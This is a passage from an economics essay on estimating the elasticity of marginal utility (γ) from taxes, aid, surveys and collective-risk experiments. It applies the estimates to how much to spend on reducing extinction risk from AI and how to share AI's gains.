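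Working hours can be used to estimate γ because a higher wage has two opposing effects on them. Each hour pays more, but people also become richer, so each extra dollar matters less to them. In the simplest case, where people live only on their earnings, the two effects cancel at γ = 1. With a higher γ, people respond to a lasting rise in wages by working less. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) applied a more general version of this reasoning to 33 studies of labour supply and found an average γ of 1. A γ above 2 would require hours to fall more sharply than in any of those studies.

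Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from consumption and asset returns. After they corrected for journals' preference for striking results, the average was about 1 in general economic settings and 2 to 7 in finance. Because the estimates differ so much between settings, an analyst cannot simply take a single private γ from the literature and use it to judge a gamble on AI.

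### Taxes and foreign aid

Taxes involve other people's incomes, so they may reveal something about inequality aversion that private choices cannot. One old principle holds that under a fair tax, everyone loses the same amount of utility. If γ = 1, this means everyone pays the same percentage of their income. If γ = 2, someone with 100,000 dollars must pay about 18 percent to lose as much utility as someone with 50,000 dollars who pays 10 percent. Under this principle, a more progressive tax schedule implies a higher γ.

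If T(y) is the tax on income y, equal sacrifice means that u(y) − u(y − T(y)) is the same at every income. Differentiating with respect to y and inserting u′(c) = c^(−γ) gives

γ = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate).

With a marginal rate of 40 percent and an average rate of 25 percent, γ is ln 0.60 / ln 0.75, or about 1.8. The estimate depends on which taxes the analyst includes. Adding a payroll tax of 8 percent on all income would reduce γ to about 1.6.

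Equal sacrifice also differs from the goal of policy models that use γ, which is to maximise total utility. A government with that goal would take more from the people to whom a dollar matters least, without trying to equalise their sacrifices. Del Campo and colleagues note the further criticism that equal sacrifice can conflict with the Pareto principle, which favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

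The "inverse-optimum" method stays closer to that aim. High taxes reduce inequality but discourage work, so economists ask which γ would make the existing tax system the best compromise. If people hardly change their hours in response to taxes, redistribution does little to reduce output, so a government that redistributes only modestly appears to have a low γ. The same tax rates imply a higher γ if people respond strongly.

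Del Campo and colleagues reviewed 435 estimates of inequality aversion from 24 studies, some of which used hypothetical choices. They left out studies based only on saving or attitudes to risk. Estimates from whole tax systems or national income distributions mostly fall between 1 and 2, and few exceed 3. Estimates from fines, foreign aid and transfers between identified people are usually below 1. Actual and hypothetical choices give similar results.

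The aid figures are based on Okun's leaky bucket, a thought experiment in which some money is lost on its way from rich to poor. If a donor country is 50 times as rich as the recipient and only 20 percent of the money arrives, a donor who thinks the transfer barely worthwhile has a γ of ln 0.20 / ln 0.02, or about 0.4. Del Campo and colleagues gathered published reports of leakage and found an average loss of 79 percent, which implies a γ between about 0.4 and 0.7. The average depends heavily on studies of education funding in Zambia, where around nine tenths of the money went missing. In a study of World Bank aid to 22 countries, the loss was only 8 percent.

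These figures probably do not measure aversion to global inequality. Donors may not know how much money disappears, and they may give to gain influence or promote stability. They may also care less about foreigners at any level of income, which differs from caring little about inequality. Del Campo and colleagues also suggest that people are more reluctant to redistribute when they can see exactly who loses.

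The choice between these estimates matters most when countries share the gains from AI. An extra dollar for someone with a tenth of a rich person's income counts about 32 times as much as an extra dollar for the rich person at γ = 1.5, but only about three times as much at γ = 0.5. A government that used the foreign-aid figure would be treating its predecessors' small aid budgets as a moral reason to share little.

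Taxes raise the same problem within a country. If wealthy voters secured a cut in the marginal rate from 40 to 30 percent, and their average rate fell from 25 to 23 percent, the implied γ would fall from 1.8 to 1.4 even though nobody's view of fairness had changed. Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates ultimately reflect the balance of political power, and call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policy shows what people believe is good. They defend the estimates as a benchmark, partly because democratic decisions may reflect social preferences and partly because a government may want to treat inequality consistently in different areas. Consistency is a good reason for a finance ministry to use the same γ for roads and hospitals, but a weaker reason to use it for AI if the technology would change who holds power.

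Moral principles can set limits on γ without data on behaviour. One principle holds that society gains when a rich person gives up a percentage of their consumption and a poor person's consumption rises by the same percentage. This principle requires γ to be above 2, and a weaker form requires it to be at least 1. None of the principles that Del Campo and colleagues reviewed rules out higher values in general.

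### What official guidance uses

In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) kept γ at 1 for discounting, although it cited estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The Treasury used 1.3 for distributional weights, which count a pound more heavily when it goes to a poorer person. In June, Freeman and Groom concluded that the plausible range for Britain was 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both purposes. At that value, an extra pound for someone with half the average income counts 2.4 times as much as a pound for someone on the average. They chose a single figure partly for simplicity and partly because experts and survey respondents thought 1 was too low, so the figure is a judgement informed by the literature rather than another independent estimate.

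According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and the autumn Budget cut the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. The new rate alone does not show that the Treasury has adopted γ = 1.25, because keeping γ at 1 and lowering expected growth from 2 to 1.5 percent would also give 3 percent, with the other terms unchanged.

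In the United States, agencies assess regulations using guidance in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The 2023 edition allowed them to weight costs and benefits by income, with a suggested γ of 1.4. In January 2025, after a change of government but no new evidence about γ, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that edition and restore the 2003 edition, which uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and does not include income weights.

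The British review also considers projects that pay off when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic. For these, Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, a benefit of 100 pounds in 30 years is worth 64 pounds today, compared with 41 pounds at 3 percent. Protection against a severe but survivable AI disaster seems to qualify for the lower rate, but the reasoning does not extend to protection against extinction. The rate is lower because an extra pound helps people more when they have become poorer, and extinction would leave nobody to receive it.

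For the largest projects, including those that may change economic growth itself, Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate. Decisions about advanced AI would belong in that group. The official γ could still be one input to the analysis, but the guidance does not provide a ready-made answer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk from AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the 10-million-dollar value of a statistical life that American agencies use to spending on AI safety. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth 1 percent of that value, or 100,000 dollars per person, more than the annual output per person of about 85,000 dollars. Spread over ten to twenty years, this sum could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year if the spending removed the whole risk.

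Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that societies can accept large costs to save lives, but it does not confirm the 10-million-dollar figure. At today's output per person, 4 percent is 3,400 dollars. If that loss had removed a 0.3 percent risk for everyone, it would have cost about 1.1 million dollars per death avoided. Jones sees little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount.

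In his model, society spends part of its income for a decade and then faces a single risk of extinction. The best share of income, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ,

where δ is the extinction risk and Ṽ is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The term η measures effectiveness, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Using rough values of η = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and Ṽ = 180, Jones obtains a spending share of about 1.8 percent.

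In his full model, the recommended budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The initial risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and the recommended budget would reduce the total risk to 0.67 percent. Most of the increase over 1.8 percent comes from a more optimistic assumption about how much spending reduces risk, since η is about 0.28 at the recommended budget rather than 0.01.

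| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |

The model uses γ = 2, but γ matters much less here than in Jones's earlier model of how long to use a dangerous AI. Solving his equation gives about 18 percent of GDP at γ = 1 and 14 percent at γ = 3. The monetary value of life is fixed at today's incomes, so γ affects only how painful it is to give up consumption during the decade of spending.

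The effectiveness of spending matters far more. If spending were one fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the initial risk were only 0.1 percent, the best budget would be zero, because even the first dollar would do more good if it were consumed instead.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. He drew the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a statistical life from 5 to 15 million dollars, and also varied effectiveness and timing. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the upper limit on initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

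These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they do not mean there is a 65 percent chance that society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP. A real government would also have to set one budget before learning which assumptions were right, and the best such budget need not equal the average across runs. Even so, in most runs the model recommends spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, roughly 290 billion dollars a year, without giving any weight to future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. If Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population, each valued at twice an average American's remaining life, the baseline recommendation rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

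Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praises the attempt but questions most of its inputs. Covid deaths were visible and the costs of preventing them fairly clear, while the danger from AI and the means of reducing it are more speculative. He suggests climate change as another comparison and puts American spending on it at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. He notes that experts' estimates of the risk from AI may depend on how a survey frames the question. If people dislike unknown probabilities as well as known risks, they might plan for the worst plausible estimate, which could justify spending more.

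Lashkari also doubts that a government can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks only how much to spend. That question would be too narrow if slowing development were cheaper than safety research, or if safety research made faster development possible.

### What the value of life implies about γ

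Evidence on how the value of a statistical life rises with income provides another estimate of γ. The formula implies that when income rises by 1 percent, this value rises by γ percent plus a small term, which is one sixth of a percent when a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Lashkari takes the observed increase to be between 0.5 and 1 percent, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, well below the 2 that Jones uses.

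A γ of 0.5 would raise the recommended safety budget only slightly, to about 19 percent of GDP. In Jones's earlier model, the effect would be much larger. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, would fall as people became richer. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, society would never stop using the AI, even though extinction would then be certain in the long run. Few people would accept that recommendation, which is a reason not to assume that a γ estimated at today's incomes would also hold at unlimited wealth.

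### From small risks to large ones

Analysts often derive the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra 1,000 dollars a year for an added one-in-10,000 annual chance of death, the implied value is 10 million dollars. The figure comes from tiny risks that people take separately, and some workers may have underestimated the danger or had few alternatives. Such studies don't measure how much money people would want in return for a 10 percent risk of death, let alone for a risk that would kill their family and everyone else at the same time.

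The utility formula shows how far the price of a small risk can be applied to larger ones, even if people understand the danger perfectly. The table assumes, as in Jones's earlier model, that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. It scales up the small-risk price in proportion to the risk and compares the result with the largest permanent cut in consumption a person would accept to avoid the risk, and with the smallest permanent rise that would compensate them for bearing it.

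| Risk of death | Small-risk price, scaled up | Largest cut, γ = 1 | Largest cut, γ = 2 | Smallest rise, γ = 1 | Smallest rise, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 26% | 23% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% | 95% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 70% | 55% | 348% | no rise is enough |

At a 1 percent risk, the figures almost agree, so Jones's main calculation still holds. At 10 percent, they differ greatly depending on whether people pay to remove a danger or are compensated for one that somebody else creates. With γ = 2, a person would give up 38 percent of their consumption to avoid the risk but would need three times their current consumption to accept it. Safety agencies usually ask what people would pay. When a company exposes the public to a new danger, the amount people would demand is arguably the fairer measure, and at γ = 2 no amount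 of money would be enough if the risk exceeded one in seven.

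## Surveys that measure attitudes to risk, inequality and time

Insurance premiums, tax rates and wages for dangerous jobs reflect many influences. In a survey, researchers can ask about one trade-off at a time and describe situations people have never faced. Economists infer γ from the choices people say they would make, which are called stated preferences. Their estimates range from below 0.1 to above 20, and much of the spread comes from how they ask the question.

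### From an answer to a number

Suppose half of a society lives on 20,000 dollars a year and the other half on 80,000. In a second society, everyone has the same income, x. The researcher lowers x until the respondent finds the two societies equally good. Someone who stops at 40,000 dollars would give up a fifth of the average income of 50,000 for equality. Their γ is 1, because the formula gives an equal income of √(20,000 × 80,000) = 40,000 when γ is 1.

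Surveys can also use Okun's leaky bucket, asking people how much of a transfer from rich to poor they would accept losing along the way. In the divided society, the richer half has four times as much as the poorer half, so at least 1/4^γ of each dollar must reach the poorer half for the transfer to be acceptable.

| γ | Equal income as good as the divided society | Largest acceptable leak |
|---|---|---|
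| 0.5 | 45,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 32,000 | 94% |
| 5 | 23,800 | 99.9% |

Few people could name their exact x, so most surveys offer a series of choices that narrows the range. A respondent who prefers equal incomes of 40,000 to the divided society, but prefers the divided society to equal incomes of 32,000, has a γ between 1 and 2. If someone still chooses equality at the last step, the survey gives only a lower limit for their γ, and any average depends on the value the analyst assigns to that person.

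### Gambles over jobs and prizes

In 2005, Kimball and colleagues put questions of this kind to a nationally representative sample of 278 Americans by telephone. Respondents imagined that they were their family's only earner and had to move because of allergies. One job in the new city would guarantee their present income for life. The other had an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. Someone who finds the two jobs equally good has γ = 2. If present income is set to 1, the utility function u = −1/c gives −1/2 and −3/2 for the two outcomes of the risky job. These average −1, which is the utility of the present income.

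By varying the size of the possible cut, the researchers estimated an average γ of 6.6 and a median of about 5. For a milder gamble, in which income might rise by 20 percent or fall by a smaller percentage, the average was 24.4. Anyone with a γ that high would turn down an even chance of doubling their lifetime income if the other possibility was a 3 percent cut. The standard formula assumes that γ stays the same whatever the stakes, but in this survey it fell as the stakes rose, even though the milder gamble involved a fifth of lifetime income. The researchers did not ask about gains larger than a doubling, and some AI scenarios involve much larger ones.

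The question mentions allergies so that both jobs are new to the respondent, and attachment to a present job doesn't favour the safe option. In an earlier American survey, the safe option was the respondent's present job, and the average γ was about 12. Kimball and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two surveys' results to people's attachment to what they already have.

In their study of income and health risks, Cropper and colleagues also offered respondents a choice between a certain sum and a coin toss for 10 or 90 dollars. The median respondent would accept about 35 dollars instead of the toss, which gives a γ of 0.74 if the formula applies to the prize alone. If the prize is added to a yearly income of 50,000 dollars, γ is about 1,000, as implausible as the values from insurance against small losses. The figure of 0.74 is therefore not evidence that people would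 take bold risks with their livelihoods.

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked respondents to choose between lotteries and between societies on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. Choosing for a grandchild keeps respondents' current jobs and debts from affecting their answers, and makes the choice about a whole life rather than a single prize. Median risk aversion was between 2 and 3.

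### What a dollar does and who should get it

To measure inequality aversion, Kimball and colleagues asked which would make a bigger difference: 1,000 dollars for a family with an income like the respondent's, or 4,000 dollars for a family with twice that income. Someone who thinks both would make the same difference has γ = 2, because 2² = 4. If the richer family would need 8,000 dollars for the difference to be the same, γ is 3. The average was 3.0 in this version and 2.3 in another, where the family like the respondent's was the richer one. People apparently favour families like their own, which raises the estimate in the first version and lowers it in the second, so the researchers think the true average lies in between.

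Cropper and colleagues obtained a far lower value of γ with a leaky-bucket question. They asked respondents whether they would take 1,000 dollars from each household in the top 40 percent of incomes and give 1,000 dollars to each household in the bottom 40 percent. About 41 percent refused, even though no money would be lost in the transfer. The median respondent accepted a loss of about 12.5 percent, which corresponds to γ = 0.07, and the average accepted loss was 32 percent, which corresponds to γ = 0.21. They calculated that the richer households have about 6.4 times the income of the poorer ones, and at that ratio a γ of 2.3 would mean accepting a loss of nearly 99 percent.

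The two surveys' results differ so much because their questions measured different things. Kimball and colleagues asked how much good money does for a family, without anyone having to lose any, while Cropper and colleagues asked about a transfer. A person can believe that 1,000 dollars helps a poor family far more than a rich one and still think the government has no right to take it from the rich one. The gap is wider because Kimball and colleagues left out people who denied that 1,000 dollars is worth more to a poor family, whereas Cropper and colleagues counted everyone who refused the transfer as having γ = 0.

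In Kaplow and Weisbach's terms, the question about families comes close to measuring α, the curvature of utility over consumption. Answers to the leaky-bucket question reflect both α and opinions about who deserves what, property and the state. A government deciding how to share the gains from AI could use the higher figure to estimate how much good a transfer would do, but the lower figure would be a better guide to how much opposition to expect.

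Political opinion strongly predicted answers to the leaky-bucket question. Among respondents who called themselves extremely liberal, 88 percent accepted the transfer when nothing leaked, compared with 16 percent of the extremely conservative. The sample had 443 liberals and 260 conservatives, so a politically balanced sample would probably have produced an even lower average.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in Britain about life satisfaction instead of money, and the link between inequality aversion and politics disappeared. Participants read about five fictional people, ranging from someone with a job they love and a close family to someone too ill to work or visit friends, and rated each life from 0 to 10. For themselves, they chose between a guaranteed life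 and a medical gamble that could lead to a better life, a worse one or, in some cases, death. For society, they chose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place.

Most participants were averse to risk, and they were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. If people disliked inequality only because they might end up at the bottom, as Harsanyi's argument implies, the two attitudes should match. The comparison is imperfect because a medical gamble that may be fatal differs in other ways from a choice between societies. The result is also evidence about β, the curvature of social welfare over well-being, because the outcomes are levels of satisfaction, so the declining value of money doesn't affect them. With 300 participants, the survey could easily have missed a modest link with politics.

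Carlsson and colleagues also tested whether people dislike inequality for reasons beyond fear for their own position. Suppose someone knows their grandchild will earn $50,000, but would accept $48,000 for the grandchild instead if everyone else's incomes were closer together. Risk cannot explain that choice, because the grandchild's income is certain in both cases. Most respondents would pay something to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality.

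In the model that Carlsson and colleagues estimated, total welfare may fall when a very rich person gets richer, because everyone else then lives in a more unequal society. Under the standard formula, an extra billion dollars for the owner of an AI company always increases total welfare, however slightly.

Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, used two methods in representative surveys of England to test whether the way of asking affects the results. In one, respondents directly traded off the average against the gap between people. In the other, they chose a society for an imaginary grandchild. Average γ was between 0.8 and 1.5 across income and health, and the grandchild questions gave the higher values. Part of that difference may come from attitudes to risk, because respondents chose without knowing where in the society the grandchild would end up. The paper's abstract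 gives this range for health but its introduction gives it for income, so it is unclear which kind of inequality respondents minded more.

### Health and the scale of the gap

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between two health programmes. The programmes differed in the life expectancy they gave a better-off and a worse-off group, with years in poor health counting for less. Under programme A, the better-off group could expect 81 years and the worse-off group 65. Under programme B, the better-off group could expect 77 years, while the worse-off group's figure started at 70 and fell by one year with each of seven questions.

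Programmes A and B give the same total when the worse-off group's figure under B is 69. The median respondent still preferred B at 67 but switched to A at 66, so they would give up about two and a half years from the two groups' combined total to narrow the gap. This corresponds to a γ of 5.36. Among all participants, 89 percent would sacrifice some total health for equality.

Life expectancy varies much less than income, so a γ of 5.36 is less extreme than it looks beside the figures for income. The table shows how much priority for the worse-off each estimate implies at the gap it applies to. For the Dutch survey, that gap is between groups with 74 and 62 healthy years.

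| Survey question | Better-off relative to worse-off | γ | Value of a gain to the worse-off relative to the better-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars for two families (Kimball and colleagues) | 2 times | 2.3 to 3.0 | 4.9 to 7.9 times |
| Transfer between households (Cropper and colleagues) | 6.4 times | 0.07 | 1.1 times |
| Years of healthy life (Robson and colleagues) | 1.2 times | 5.36 | 2.6 times |

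The Dutch respondents had the highest γ, but they favoured the worse-off less strongly than the Americans who compared the two families. A finance ministry that applied 5.36 to incomes would value a dollar for someone on half the average income 41 times as highly as a dollar for someone on the average income, which nothing in the Dutch answers supports. The health figure would be relevant to AI if, for example, a new treatment for ageing could add either many years to the lives of people who already live long or fewer years to the lives of people who die young.

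The formula cannot explain some egalitarian choices. In the last Dutch question, programme B left the worse-off group with 64 years, so both groups would live longer under A, and no value of γ can justify choosing B. Cropper and colleagues found the same pattern with cancer risks, where 29 percent of respondents preferred a risk of 9 in both regions of a state to a risk of 1 in one region and 9 in the other. About half of these people mentioned fairness, equality or helping as many residents as possible in explaining their answers.

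These respondents have a large effect on the estimates. The median answer on cancer risk, which includes them, gives an inequality aversion of 2.8 on a scale that Cropper and colleagues adapted for risks. The average, which excludes them because the formula would assign them an infinite value, is 0.72. Some of them may have misread the question. Robson and colleagues found fewer extreme patterns, though still some, among participants who passed their comprehension checks.

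The Dutch survey repeated the questions with the groups labelled as the richest and poorest fifth of the population. Among people whose answers fitted the formula, 52 percent chose as before, 31 percent gave up more total health when the worse-off group was poor, and 18 percent gave up less. About half therefore cared who the groups were as well as how long they would live, which a single γ for health cannot capture.

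### Spending now or later

Survey questions about time have to separate impatience from the effect of growing richer. Kimball and colleagues first asked respondents to suppose that their income would stay the same, and to choose between paying 200 dollars for a necessary purchase now and paying 210 dollars in a year. They then repeated the choice, with larger later payments, for a case in which income and spending were about to double. If someone would pay up to 210 dollars later when income stays the same and up to 315 dollars when it doubles, the ratio of the two answers is 1.5. Impatience affects both answers equally, so this ratio reflects only the lower value of a dollar to a richer person. Because spending doubles, 2^γ = 1.5, and γ is about 0.58.

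The median in the survey was about 0.6, far below the figures for risk and inequality. But the question concerns one person's spending in two consecutive years, whereas γ in the Ramsey rule compares people who live at different dates. A person may treat a richer stranger in 2080 differently from their own richer self next year. Atkinson and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed for policy by asking more than 3,000 people about risk, income inequality between places and income inequality across time. The answers were only weakly correlated, so the researchers warned against using evidence on risk or spatial inequality to set γ in a discount rate.

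Kimball and colleagues included a fourth kind of curvature, for gifts to adult children. They asked parents how much poorer a child would have to be before they would give up 5 percent of their own income to help, and then offered a tax credit that halved the cost. If the credit hardly changes whom parents would help, their γ is high. Gifts and small gambles produced the highest medians in the study, which reached 13.2. Only 97 respondents had children old enough for the gift questions, so the estimate for gifts is rough. It still suggests that concern for one's own descendants follows different rules from concern for poor strangers, which matters if researchers use questions about grandchildren to learn what people want for future generations.

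### Careless answers, hypothetical stakes and narrow samples

The weak correlations could be due to errors in people's answers. If half the variation in the answers to each question came from mistakes and guesses, a true correlation of 0.6 between risk aversion and inequality aversion would show up as only 0.3. Researchers who question each person only once cannot tell whether the true correlation is weak or errors make it look weak.

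Kimball and colleagues therefore interviewed 207 of their respondents again after six months. They treated changes in the answers as error and estimated how the underlying attitudes were related after correcting for it. The correlation was 0.84 between the two versions of the inequality question and 0.87 between the two versions of the risk question. It was only about 0.3 between risk and inequality, and the attitude to time was almost unrelated to either. Error alone is thus unlikely to explain why the three attitudes are so weakly related. With so few respondents, the estimates are imprecise, and Kimball and colleagues call the link between risk and inequality only suggestive.

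Re-interviewing respondents can detect guesses but not persistent misunderstandings. Cropper and colleagues tested comprehension with four true-or-false statements about the cancer programmes, and only 32 percent of respondents judged all four correctly. In the coin toss, 15 percent gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a certain 10 dollars to a toss that would pay at least 10 dollars. People who rushed through the survey made more of these errors.

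Robson and colleagues used stricter checks. For their main analysis they kept only the 472 of 1,101 participants who could read a simple graph, understood the scenario, took at least five minutes and gave consistent answers in a pattern the researchers could classify. Stricter checks make the answers more reliable but the sample less representative. The researchers reweighted the remaining group to match the Dutch population by age, sex and education, but this doesn't correct the results if people who read graphs easily hold different views about equality from people who don't.

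Researchers can train respondents instead of excluding them. Costa-Font and Cowell describe an English project in which respondents watched a video presenting opposing arguments or used a spreadsheet that showed them what their answers implied. After the training, people still valued a health gain for the poorest fifth more than one for the richest fifth, by multiples of 2.6 and 7.0. Their concern for equality persisted after reflection, although its strength remained uncertain.

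| Study | Respondents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsson and colleagues | A small-scale study | Choices on behalf of an imaginary grandchild |
| Kimball and colleagues | 278 Americans, nationally representative | Second interview with 207 people; two versions of the risk and inequality questions |
| Atkinson and colleagues | More than 3,000 people | Risk, inequality and time in one survey |
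| Cropper and colleagues | 913 American internet users, older and better educated than average | Comprehension test; different question orders and sizes of risk |
| Costa-Font and Cowell | Representative surveys of England | Two methods, each for income and health |
| Cooper and colleagues | 300 people in Britain, with quotas for age, sex and party | Trial run with 20 people on live video; random order of tasks |
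| Robson and colleagues | 1,101 Dutch adults from a random sample of households | Five checks on the quality of answers |

Even with these precautions, the stakes remain hypothetical, because a researcher can pay out 90 dollars but cannot double someone's lifetime income or shorten the lives of half a country. Kimball and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who chose risky jobs in a survey were also more likely to smoke and to own risky assets. This suggests that researchers can use the questions to distinguish cautious people from bold ones. It gives less support to any particular value of γ, since a person could exaggerate their caution and still rank correctly against others.

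Survey answers about inequality aversion are hard to check against behaviour, because votes and donations also depend on many other things. Respondents can also look generous in a questionnaire by giving away other people's money and none of their own. Del Campo's review found similar estimates from actual and hypothetical choices, which is somewhat reassuring, but only for transfers of the size that governments already make.

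Narrow samples may be a larger problem for AI than for a national health service, because the risks and gains of advanced AI would extend to everyone, while most of the surveys in the table covered people in rich countries. The choice of sample can change a policy estimate. Economists usually calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, with attitudes to time and risk from North America and Europe. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) uses representative data from across the world, and finds that the cost is substantially higher with attitudes from the global north than with those from the south. The difference is larger when each person, rather than each country, has equal weight.

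### Whether one γ can serve all three roles

The best evidence for a single number comes from behaviour. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* compares British income taxes, saving, spending patterns and insurance purchases, and finds that all four are consistent with a γ of about 1.5. One number may therefore adequately summarise average behaviour in one country. But averages can agree even if the people who are cautious with their own money are not the ones who care about equality.

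When researchers ask the same individuals about risk, inequality and time, a single number does not fit their answers. In *Risk, inequality and time in the welfare economics of climate change*, an earlier report on the survey of more than 3,000 people, Hepburn, Sælen and colleagues (2008) concluded that the standard model has too few parameters. Kimball and colleagues also reject a single γ, because both its typical values and the ranking of individuals change from one kind of choice to another.

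The choice of survey question would matter a great deal for AI policy. The table below shows the results of using three values from Kimball and colleagues' survey in two calculations from earlier sections. The first is Jones's model of how long to use an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The second is the Ramsey rule with ordinary growth of 2 percent and no pure time preference.

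| Source of γ | γ | Best length of use of the AI | Present value of 100 dollars in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own spending over time | 0.6 | Never stop | 55 dollars |
| Inequality between families | 2.3 | 3.6 years | 10 dollars |
| Large gambles over income | 5 | 15 months | 67 cents |

The two calculations should not take γ from the same row. The decision to run the AI is a gamble, so its γ should come from evidence about large risks, while the γ in the discount rate should come from evidence about people who live at different times. Surveys about inequality are the relevant source for a third question, how to share the gains.

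Even when researchers match the question to the decision, these surveys don't fully measure attitudes to extinction risk, because the job gambles concern one family's income and the medical gambles concern only the participant's own life.

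## Experiments on risks that a whole group bears together

Suppose 100 people each face a separate 1 percent risk of death. On average, one of them will die. If they instead face a single event with a 1 percent chance of killing them all, each person's risk and the average number of deaths stay the same. But the chance that somebody dies falls from 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100) to 1 percent, and the chance that everyone dies rises from practically zero to 1 percent.

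Human extinction is the extreme case of a collective risk. If each person's chance of death is the same, the sum of everyone's expected utility is the same whether people bear the risk separately or together. An estimate of the risk-aversion parameter γ based on separate risks therefore cannot show which situation people would find worse.

A society has to judge the death toll as a whole to prefer either the shared risk or the separate ones. If the badness of a disaster rises with the square of the number of deaths, the shared risk is about 50 times as bad as the separate ones. Economists call this attitude catastrophe aversion. If badness rises only with the square root, the shared risk is about an eighth as bad. One reason to hold the second view is that the shared risk leaves a 99 percent chance that nobody dies or grieves. Among 8 billion people, separate risks of 1 percent would almost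 certainly kill about 80 million.

### Equal chances and equal fates

There are two rival ways to judge risks that a group bears together. Under the ex ante principle, a judge assesses each person's prospects beforehand and then compares people. Under the ex post principle, a judge assesses how each possible outcome would leave everyone and then weighs the outcomes by their probabilities. *Managing social risks* (Rohde and Rohde, 2015) illustrates the difference with an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a benefit can go either to Ann for certain or to Ann or Bob on the toss of a coin. A judge who cares about fair chances has a reason to toss the coin, but one who looks only at final outcomes does not, because one person ends up with nothing either way.

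The table applies both principles to four arrangements for the group of 100. Each has an average of one death.

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody dies | Chance that everyone dies | Equal chances beforehand | Equal fates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 100% | 0 | No | No |
| One person dies, drawn by lot | 100% | 0 | Yes | No |
| Separate risks of 1% | 63% | Practically 0 | Yes | Only if nobody dies |
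| Shared risk of 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes | Always |

An ex ante judge has no reason to choose among the last three. An ex post judge who dislikes unequal outcomes should prefer the shared risk, because everyone then lives or dies together. Inequality aversion can thus favour the arrangement that might wipe out the group, and someone averse to catastrophe must accept some inequality to avoid it.

If everyone in a large population separately tosses a coin for an income of either 50,000 or 100,000 dollars, about half end up rich and half poor. At an inequality aversion of 1, this is as good as everyone having 70,700 dollars. If one toss decides for everyone, there is no inequality, and the gamble is worth more than 70,700 dollars each if society's aversion to shared risk is below 1, and less if it is above 1. The standard sum of utilities treats separate and shared tosses as equally good, which is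 correct only if the aversions to inequality and shared risk are equal.

### Unequal losses and shared losses in Spain

Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, compared people's aversion to unequal outcomes with their aversion to risks that a whole group bears together. In July 2012, interviewers questioned people at home in and around Madrid and Barcelona and obtained 414 valid sets of answers. Respondents imagined a community of 1,000 people who would all be seriously ill for two weeks during the next year and then recover fully. They compared this with two alternatives. In the inequality question, 500 people chosen at random would be ill for longer and the other 500 would stay healthy. In the risk question, there was an even chance that all 1,000 would be ill for longer and an even chance that nobody would be ill.

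Across the questions, the longer illness rose from three weeks to six. When it lasts four weeks, the average loss is the same as when everyone is ill for two. Someone who rejects the alternative even at three weeks therefore accepts an average loss of two weeks instead of one and a half to avoid inequality or shared risk. Similar questions covered lost weeks of household income.

| Type of loss | Rejected unequal losses even at three weeks | Rejected a shared risk even at three weeks |
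|---|---|---|
| Health | 20.5% | 24.4% |
| Income | 38.9% | 28.7% |

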